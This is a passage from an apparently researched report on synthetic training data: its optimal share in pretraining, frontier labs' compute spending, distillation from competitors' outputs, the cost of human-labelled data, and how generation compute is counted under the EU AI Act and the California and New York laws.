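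By the same hourly figures, repeating the human text until the 1.1B student stopped improving took about 340 hours, so SYNPRO used 1.8 times as much compute to gain four points. Yu and Xiong did not test whether using the extra compute to train a larger student would have worked better.

### The best share of synthetic text

In most experiments, models trained only on generated text do worse than models trained on a mixture of generated and human text, which suggests that generated text cannot fully replace human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, which draws on more than a thousand models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters, found that synthetic text alone did not significantly outperform ordinary web text, while mixtures of the two did. Mixtures with one third or two thirds rephrased text gave similar results, but textbook-style text did markedly better at one third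 than at two thirds.

Other experiments suggest that the best share of synthetic text rises with model size. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a generator that learns how documents in a corpus relate to one another and uses them to write new ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports tests of mixing such text with human text at the trillion-token scale. The best amount of synthetic text was about 125 billion tokens for a 3B model and 250 billion for a 6B model.

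| Study | Student's parameters | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, rephrased text | 100 million to 3 billion | about a third |
| Niklaus and colleagues, 21 billion training tokens | 1.2 billion | 60 to 80% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 and 6 billion | 12.5% and 25% |
| Roberts and colleagues, plentiful human text | up to 22 billion | under 10%, rising to 32% with compute |
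| Roberts and colleagues, 5 billion human tokens | 3 billion | 13%, rising to 71% with compute |

The best shares differ partly because the studies used different tests. Niklaus and colleagues averaged benchmark scores, which tend to favour text in the form of problems and answers. Roberts and colleagues found that a 32 per cent share was best for predicting varied text. For mathematics and code, their fitted law predicts that rewrites alone work best once the budget is large enough, probably because educational web pages contain little of either.

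The best share of generated text also depends on the quality of the human text. When Roberts and colleagues replaced the educational pages with DCLM, a stronger web corpus, the best share for predicting varied text fell to about 8 to 10 per cent. Leading developers filter their text carefully, so they may gain less from rewriting than these experiments suggest, unless they run short of human text.

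Few of these results come from large models. The largest student models had 2 billion parameters in SYNPRO, 600 million in Qin and colleagues' work, and 3 billion in the test with a self-trained rewriter. The trends with model size are also inconsistent. SYNPRO's advantage over repetition shrank as the student grew, as Qin and colleagues would predict, but its score improved relative to distinct human text. Arcee's Trinity Large shows that a much larger model can train on trillions of generated tokens, but that one run doesn't show how well the model would have done with more human text.

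## What frontier developers spend on generating data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how much data they generate. The best available way to estimate what such companies spend on it is to take their whole computing budget for developing models and subtract what they spent on everything else. This budget, called research compute, covers the final training run of each released model, experiments, data generation and models that the company never releases.

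### Research compute and final training runs

Epoch AI has estimated the cost of the final training runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI is the largest of the three. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. The first two columns of figures below are from Denain and Wu, and the last two are calculated from them.

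| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs | Final training runs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

The OpenAI total comes from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later described. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread it over two years and therefore paid $2 billion in 2024. If OpenAI spread it over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8 per cent. If it did not spread the cost, the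 total would be $4 billion and the share 12 per cent. The documents also used projections for the last quarter of the year.

Most of OpenAI's $480 million is the estimated cost of one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. It inferred the number of chips partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. The middle of each range gives about $390 million, the lowest values give $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. The 9.6 per cent is therefore rough, but even at the highest value, final training runs would take only about a quarter of the budget.

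The two Chinese companies' budgets come from their prospectuses, and the uncertainty is in the cost of their training runs. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, since a company pays for a model before releasing it. They converted each model's FLOP into dollars 50,000 times, drawing the chip price and utilisation at random from plausible ranges, and took the median.

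MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent. That figure is too low, because Denain and Wu could exclude Hailuo's training runs but not the research behind them. Z.ai's share is sensitive to the dates chosen. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company expenses shows that Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, which leaves only about $33 million for the six months before. The same breakdown gives MiniMax $142 million for three quarters, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for four, so the two analyses must have counted something differently.

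The percentages are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments use chips less fully than a long training run does, because researchers wait between runs and some jobs fail. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

### How much of the remainder could be data generation

According to Denain and Wu, the remainder includes spending on synthetic data, experiments at various scales, and unreleased models. None of the three companies has published a figure for data generation alone, so the remainder gives only an upper bound on what each spent on corpora generated in advance. For OpenAI in 2024, that bound is $4.5 billion.

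The bound excludes some reinforcement learning rollouts, because Epoch AI counts a model's post-training as part of its final training run. The $480 million therefore includes the rollouts that produced OpenAI's released reasoning models, while the remainder includes those from abandoned runs. Neither figure includes customers' use of the models, which has its own line in the accounts, usually called inference. Generating training data is also inference, but it belongs under research.

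The costs of known corpora suggest that rephrased text takes up very little of the remainder. Even at REWIRE's speed, generating 8 trillion tokens, about as many as were available for Trinity Large, would cost $11 million to $21 million, less than half of 1 per cent of OpenAI's $4.5 billion. For MiniMax or Z.ai, the same corpus would take 6 to 19 per cent of the remainder, so companies of their size would have reason to generate it with a smaller model.

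Data for difficult tasks could cost far more. Suppose a developer used a generator as large as the new model to record agents, and these recordings supplied 5 per cent of the tokens for a $390 million training run. On the illustrative figures for agents, each kept token takes four times as much compute to make as to train on, so generation would add 20 per cent to the run's FLOP. If generation used a third as much of the chips' capacity as training does, it would add 60 per cent to the cost, or about $230 million. That is only 5 per cent of OpenAI's remainder. Trial generations could multiply the cost of generation several times, but experiments and unreleased models probably took most of the money in 2024.

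### Spending through the third quarter of 2026

Budgets have grown severalfold since those estimates. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Zitron (2026) first reported OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the *Financial Times* independently verified them.

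A Chinese news report on the same accounts, *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), breaks down OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion of the $19.2 billion it spent on research and development, and another $6.0 billion under the cost of serving customers, for a total of $16.6 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. That implies about $16.7 billion in 2025, so the payments to Microsoft appear to be a good approximation of OpenAI's compute bill, although they may include other charges and leave out other suppliers.

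Anthropic's figures come from press reports for 2025 and from its own prospectus for 2026. Epoch AI used reporting by The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. Epoch AI derived the cost of serving customers, $2.7 billion, from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 per cent. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must publish before selling shares to the public.

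Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to its filing as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing lists a third-quarter expense of $9.9 billion, or 58 per cent of revenue, according to 钛媒体's Chinese-language business news item *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

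| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $6.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | $16.6 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | | | $50 billion |
| Anthropic, 2023 | | | $0.4 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | | | $18.8 billion |

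The 2023 figure comes from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis that estimates OpenAI's growth at 3x per year.

Anthropic's spending on compute grew more in 2026 than the amount of compute it used. Its third-quarter expense included $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost well above the price in its long-term contracts (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it is moving from buying cloud services to leasing equipment, whose cost it will spread over several years. Its expense in any one quarter is therefore becoming a less reliable measure of how much compute it used.

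Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in arithmetic operations grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved more at generating text than at arithmetic, so generating data should be getting cheaper relative to training on it.

#### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic's compute expense appears to cover both customers' use and research, but the total does not show the split. Serving customers cost 60 per cent of revenue in 2025. At that rate, it would cost $10.2 billion on the third quarter's revenue of $17.0 billion, which is more than Anthropic's entire compute expense, so the share must now be smaller. If it were 30 per cent, about $4.8 billion would remain for research in that quarter, and at 45 per cent, $2.3 billion would remain.

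Token counts would narrow this range. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic does not disclose how many tokens its models processed for customers or the cost per token. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require both, just as it requires oil producers to report barrels produced and the average production cost per barrel. Anyone could then calculate the cost of serving customers and subtract it from the total. Isolating data generation would also require a count of the tokens that Anthropic's models processed for its own research.

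Kaplan's figure of under 10²⁶ FLOP for most Claude models released in 2026 suggests that final training runs took a modest part of Anthropic's budget. At $2 per H100-hour and 25 per cent utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $220 million. At 5 per cent utilisation, which would suit a run made up almost entirely of rollouts, it costs $1.1 billion. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of the year. It uses several kinds of chip and pays different prices, but these estimates would have to be very wrong for a typical final run to be a major part of that sum.

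### Buying a competitor's outputs

A developer can avoid the cost of building a strong generator, including the research compute, by training on the outputs of another company's model. If that model is open, the developer pays only for the chips to run it, as Nvidia did with DeepSeek-V3.2. If it is closed, the developer pays the standard price per token, or nothing where access is free.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. According to Denain and Wu, it attributed the most exchanges to MiniMax, more than 13 million. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. That would be about 7,700 tokens per exchange. The total would be more than the roughly 70 billion tokens Nvidia used to post-train Nemotron 3 Ultra.

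At list prices, this volume costs little by the standards of these companies. If Claude's price averaged between $5 and $25 per million tokens, counting prompts and answers together, the 100 billion tokens would cost between $0.5 million and $2.5 million, or 4 to 19 cents per exchange. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year, so the purchase would have added less than 2 per cent to that. Discounts or free accounts would lower the cost, while long answers from the most expensive models would raise it.

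Buying synthetic data at a competitor's list price is expensive per token. Training a student model with 40 billion active parameters once on 100 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, which costs about $53,000 at $2 an hour and 25 per cent utilisation. Buying those tokens would cost between 9 and 47 times as much. Generating them with an open model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, would take 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and cost about $83,000 at 5 per cent utilisation, before counting the prompts. A developer would therefore pay the list price only if the competitor's answers were considerably better than those of the best open model.

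The buyer also pays for very little of the research that made the generator good. At the 40 per cent gross margin Epoch AI used for 2025, $2.5 million of purchases would have left Anthropic $1 million after the cost of serving them. Anthropic spent about four thousand times that much on research compute that year.

#### How much distillation is worth

Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. At the prices assumed above, a buyer would pay between $20,000 and $100,000 for them. How close the smaller model comes to R1 depends on its size. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, while distilled models with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6, 55.5 and 28.9 per cent respectively. On MATH, a set of easier problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored less than five points below R1.

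The compute that distillation saves also varies with the test. To match distilled models on MATH, ordinary pretraining would need more than a hundred times as much compute, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it would need only several times as much. Epoch AI guesses that, across many abilities at once, distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving.

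Epoch AI concludes that distillation narrows but does not close a tenfold gap in compute. Distilled models may do well on benchmarks that resemble their training data and worse elsewhere, and leading companies can keep their best models private. A student model also needs its own reinforcement learning to become reliable across many kinds of tasks, which is partly why Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 without a stronger teacher.

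Spending patterns offer little evidence of how much the accused companies saved. A company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax's share of 22.6 per cent fits this pattern, but Z.ai's 12.3 per cent does not. MiniMax's share is also no longer higher than Z.ai's when its Hailuo video models are excluded, and Claude does not produce video that could be used to train those models.

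### Data made by people

Generated data is an alternative to data that developers buy from people, such as expert solutions, graded answers and new problems with known answers. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* compares the 2024 revenue of the main data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the compute cost of the final training runs of six leading models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. It estimates that the labelling revenue was 3.1 times the compute cost.

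The comparison overstates the cost of human data relative to compute. The labelling companies' revenue includes work for customers other than the makers of those six models, and the compute figure covers only final training runs. Labelling cost 3.1 times as much as those runs. If final runs take about a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI, labelling would equal about 30 per cent of the research compute budget. If final runs take the same share as at MiniMax, labelling would equal 70 per cent.

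Zhu and Kang also report that spending on labelling grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while spending on compute grew by a factor of 1.3. They acknowledge that most of the labelling figure comes from Mercor, which grew from almost nothing. The figure cannot describe the whole industry's revenue, because Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024. If the industry's total that year was $1 billion or $2 billion, 88-fold growth would mean it took in less than $25 million in 2023. Scale AI's forecast that its revenue would more than double to $2 billion in 2025 is a better guide to growth.

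Zhu and Kang's case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per problem. MiniMax trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning on about 140,000 problems, using about $500,000 of compute. At the assumed price, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times the compute cost. MiniMax reported selecting the problems carefully but did not say that people wrote them, and it could have taken many from existing collections. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, Zhu and Kang estimate $60,000 for 600 annotated examples and $360 for compute. That ratio is high mainly because the training run was tiny.

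Company accounts set loose limits on the actual spending. In 2025 OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development, excluding payments to Microsoft. That total had to cover staff, other suppliers and any purchased data. In the first nine months of the same year, MiniMax spent $86 million on everything other than compute and staff, including marketing.

The price gap between the two kinds of data is much clearer than the totals. The table converts the costs of several kinds of data into dollars per million tokens, assuming an expert's problem and solution run to 1,000 tokens.

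| Source of data | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Web text rephrased by a 1.7B model (FinePhrase) | $0.05 to $0.09 |
| Text written by an open model of DeepSeek-R1's size | about $0.80 |
| Web text rewritten by a 70B model (REWIRE) | $1.30 to $2.70 |
| A competitor's outputs at the assumed list prices | $5 to $25 |
| Problems written by experts at $100 each | $100,000 |

An expert's work costs thousands of times as much per token as even the outputs of a competitor's model, but developers need far less of it. A problem with a reliable answer can also be reused for thousands of rollouts. If a model attempts a $100 problem 128 times and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, the problem adds about $78 to the cost of each million tokens, or about 100 times the cost of generating them with an open model of R1's size. This gives developers a strong reason to have models write the problems too,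 as Microsoft AI did for its simulated services, and to pay people mainly for tasks that models cannot yet write or check.

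## How generation compute is counted in law and in forecasts

Several laws place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a training compute threshold, so those duties can depend on whether the compute used to generate data counts as training compute. The European Union counts it for its most demanding rules, with exceptions. California and New York count compute used for reinforcement learning but do not mention data that a developer generates in advance. Epoch AI leaves the compute used to generate such data out of its estimates of training compute.

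### The European Union's two tests

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the relevant compute as the total used by methods that improve a model before release, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

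The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how to calculate the total. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives "training compute" two meanings:

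- **The 10²³ FLOP test** helps decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. It counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters.
- **The 10²⁵ FLOP test** for systemic risk counts, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

The two counts can differ widely. When Nguyen and colleagues rewrote web text for their 7B student, the rewriting took roughly 10²³ FLOP and the training about 6 × 10²¹. The lower test would count only the training. The annex does not mention reinforcement learning rollouts. The general rule clearly covers them in the systemic-risk test, but whether generating a rollout contributes "directly" to a parameter update is debatable.

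The narrow meaning also affects companies that adapt other developers' models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If neither the original nor the modified model has systemic risk, compute used to generate the fine-tuning data doesn't count toward that threshold.

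For the systemic-risk test, the annex requires a developer that uses synthetic data that is not publicly accessible to count the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded text. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. A low acceptance rate therefore raises both the compute counted under the test and the developer's costs.

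The rule applies to private data whoever generated it, so a developer that buys a competitor's outputs has to estimate the compute used by a model whose size it may not know. In practice the uncertainty hardly matters. A generator with 100 billion active parameters would use 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of the threshold, to process 100 billion tokens, the volume MiniMax may have obtained from Claude.

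The annex lists compute that developers need not count, including:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them, including failed attempts at generating data
- training the parent model in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work

Developers may calculate the total from the model's size and token count or from chip-hours, peak speed and utilisation, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. The chip-hour method is poorly suited to data generation unless the developer measures utilisation. The Commission's worked examples assume 50 per cent of peak speed, and a developer that applied that figure to generation running at 10 per cent would overstate the compute fivefold.

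### An invented case

Suppose a developer trains a model with 80 billion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the parameter updates take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Part of the corpus comes from a generator with 100 billion active parameters, which reads 10 trillion tokens and writes 10 trillion. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer keeps 4 trillion of the generated tokens and discards the rest.

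| Treatment of the generated data | Parameter updates | Generation that counts | Total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 8 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Private, if discarded text did not count | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Published | 8 × 10²⁴ | 0 | 8 × 10²⁴ | No |

The model is identical in all three rows. If the developer keeps the data private, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The developer can argue in the notification that the model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

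Only models fairly close to the threshold can change category in this way. In the earlier example of a corpus that was 40 per cent rephrased text, generation added between 11 and 37 per cent to pretraining compute, depending on the generator's size. At 37 per cent, counting generation changes the category only of models whose parameter updates take between 7.3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3 70B, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, would have stayed below the threshold even with that addition, and Meta's 405B model used almost four times the threshold without any generated data.

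### What the exclusions reward

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. This reason makes sense for a developer that downloads a corpus such as FinePhrase or crawls web pages that contain model-written text. It does not apply to a developer that generated the data itself and knows how much compute it used, but the exclusion as written covers that developer too. The annex also does not specify when the data must become public or under what licence, so a developer might publish its corpus after training, on terms that forbid competitors from training on it.

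A developer gives away little by publishing a corpus of rephrased web text like FinePhrase, because it takes little compute to generate and competitors could easily make their own. Recordings of agents at work are more valuable, and a developer would probably rather accept the extra duties than publish them. The exclusion therefore encourages developers to release rephrased text, which helps small developers and lets outsiders inspect part of the training data.

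The exclusion for failed experiments depends on how a developer describes its work. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts, generates a trillion tokens with each and trains only on the output of the best one. It could describe the other nine trillion tokens as discarded samples, which count, or as failed experiments, which do not. In the invented case, reclassifying all the discarded text as failed experiments would lower the total to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. Genuine experiments can also be large, as Pleias's trials for SYNTH were, and the annex would exclude those that failed.

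The wording of this exclusion may also become harder to apply, because it covers compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans, and AI agents now do a growing share of research at the leading companies. If an agent runs an experiment, draws the lesson and changes the training code itself, the exclusion does not literally apply.

#### Distillation

The exclusion for parent models creates the largest gap between the legal count and the compute behind a model. A developer could train a very large model, keep it private and use it to generate training data for a smaller one. The forward passes that generate private data count towards the smaller model's total, but training the parent does not. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes this as a possible loophole and calculates that if a distilled model can be ten times smaller than its teacher, a developer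 could match the teacher with roughly a tenth of the compute. That is an upper estimate, and Epoch AI more cautiously guesses a severalfold saving across many abilities.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all the compute that a developer expends upstream of the final system, mainly to close this loophole. It criticises recommendations by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for letting a developer train on a teacher's outputs without counting the compute used to train the teacher. Read literally, the paper's proposal covers compute "that the developer expends", so it would not include a teacher that another company trained.

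*Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further and counts every computation that could have affected a model's output, including data preparation and the training of any model that supplied the data. It stops tracing only where a person has significantly changed the material. Such a count is hard to evade, but it is a poor measure of ability. An 8B model trained on a few thousand answers from Llama 3 405B would be assigned the larger model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cross the EU threshold, though it might be no more capable than other 8B models. The larger model's compute would also be counted again for every model trained on its answers.

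Two other parts of the EU rules limit what a developer gains from distillation. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A company may also have duties for a parent model it never sells, because the FAQ treats a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service. It is unclear whether generating training data counts as such a process.

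#### Graders

The annex excludes the training of reward models but does not mention running them. Under the general rule, running a grader should count, since choosing better data improves the student model. Whether it counts can change the total considerably, since grading used nearly all of the compute in the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues. A developer that treated grading as diagnostic work, which the annex excludes, could leave out most of the compute used to make such data.

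### California and New York

Both state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended definition as nearly a copy of California's. The New York definition counts only modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible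 Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Both definitions are most naturally read as excluding the compute used to generate data. Neither names data generation, they list stages that follow the original training run but none that come before it, and writing a corpus does not modify a model. A regulator might still argue that preparing a corpus belongs to the original run. Rollouts do count on this reading, because both definitions name reinforcement learning.

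| Compute | EU, 10²³ test | EU, 10²⁵ test | California and New York, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing rollouts in reinforcement learning | Unclear | Yes, by the general rule | Yes, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Generating private synthetic data | No | Yes, including discarded text | No mention |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No | No mention |
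| Training a parent model for distillation | No | No | No mention |

This gives developers in the two states a reason to generate text before training instead of during it. When a model generates rollouts and learns from them in the same run, the developer must count the compute for both generation and training. If the developer saves those rollouts and uses them to train a new model, as Microsoft AI did when a run collapsed, the new model's count arguably includes only the training compute.

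New York's original text dealt with part of this problem. According to a client alert on JD Supra, it applied to models that cost more than $100 million in compute and took over 10²⁶ operations, and to models distilled from them using more than $5 million of compute. Distillation included training a smaller model on a larger one's output. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25 per cent utilisation, $5 million buys about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the distillation rule would have covered models far below the 10²⁶ threshold. The amendment removed the cost conditions and the distillation rule.

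California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in *California SB 53* (2025) by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. In the bill's findings, the Legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

### Epoch AI's objections to compute thresholds

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and models trained with more compute were reliably more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) could still treat fine-tuning compute as small by comparison, though it noted that there was no standard way to measure training compute. A joint article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind gives three reasons why compute has become a worse guide to capability.

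A FLOP of reasoning training can improve a model far more than a FLOP of pretraining. With little extra training compute, OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, and 95 per cent on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, compared with 50 per cent. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when answering, rather than from training. The advantage per FLOP is probably smaller now that some developers use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

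The writers also object that thresholds miss compute outside pretraining and post-training. They put data generation for Microsoft's Phi-4 at about 25 per cent of its pretraining compute, but note that Phi-4 is an extreme case. Much of the work around synthetic data is hard to classify. Moonshot had models write training environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and scoring rules. Developers also use models to filter and extend existing text. In distillation, the student's capabilities can depend more on the teacher's training than on its own. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute.

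Their remaining objection is that a model's abilities also depend on the tools around it. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model much better at programming without further training. This objection applies to any test of a model in isolation, including benchmarks, so it is a weaker argument against compute in particular.

Data generation matters mainly for the objection that some compute goes uncounted. Better accounting, like the EU rule's, could partly answer that objection. The writers still favour using compute because developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure is comparable between companies. They suggest using it to pick out models for closer scrutiny, alongside evaluations of what each model can do. They also raise the option of regulating whole organisations, which would remove the need to decide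 what counts as training.

Epoch AI's estimates also exclude synthetic data generation, counting only pretraining and post-training compute. The EU threshold includes generation, so the two aren't directly comparable. For Phi-4, adding generation would raise a pretraining-only estimate by a quarter.

### Anthropic's 10²⁶ FLOP statement

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute.

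backslashN reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but neither that post nor IT之家's report mentions data generation, so the figure may exclude it. If a Claude model took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without generation, adding 11 to 37 per cent would bring the total to between 8.9 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁶. The difference would matter to a forecaster who uses the figure to estimate how efficiently Anthropic turns compute into capability. It would not change the model's position under current law, since the model is well above the EU threshold either way and the state laws do not appear to count generation.

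The word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes on LessWrong, commented under backslashN's post that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. He had previously guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the announcement he halved his estimate of the cluster, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He also revised his assumptions about the number format, how fully Anthropic uses its chips, and the training tokens per parameter, which he cut from 120 to 60. An error in any of these can easily change the estimate by more than the compute needed to generate a rephrased corpus.

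McCandlish concluded from the figures that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models, and said it had left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes its training is more efficient. If California adopted 10²⁵ without changing which compute it counts, the invented model with private data would be below the state's threshold but above the EU's, even though the two thresholds would be the same number.

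Anthropic has also proposed that companies report how they allocate their compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out this measure alongside others on AI-led research and the oversight of agents, and the company plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data. Such a report would show how much compute data generation adds only if it listed generation separately from experiments and training.

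### Where generation can run

Outsiders often estimate a training run's compute from the size of the company's largest cluster and the length of the run, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.5. This method works because the chips in a large training run have to be close together.

Each copy of a generator needs little hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model takes up 24 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100. A model with 750 billion parameters in total needs about 1.5 terabytes, or about twenty H100s, which is still a tiny fraction of a training cluster. The copies don't need to be connected, so a company can run thousands of them in different places.

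The finished text is also easy to move. At about four bytes per token, 8 trillion tokens take up roughly 32 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about seven hours. So the synthetic data generation that Zuckerberg mentioned when asked about training at several sites could be moved to another site even if the training run could not.

Older chips are also better suited to generation than to training. The 80-gigabyte version of Nvidia's A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed but about 60 per cent of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can load parameters. With small batches, loading parameters is the bottleneck, so the A100's speed is closer to the H100's than it would be in training. A company can therefore train on its newest chips and generate data on its older ones.

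Chips that serve customers are another source of capacity, because demand falls at night and the chips already run the right software. If a company can spare 100,000 H100s for six hours a night, the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of generation in the invented case would take about 11 million H100-hours at 10 per cent of peak speed, or 19 nights. An estimate based on the training cluster would omit this compute, and the company's accounts might record part of its cost under serving customers.

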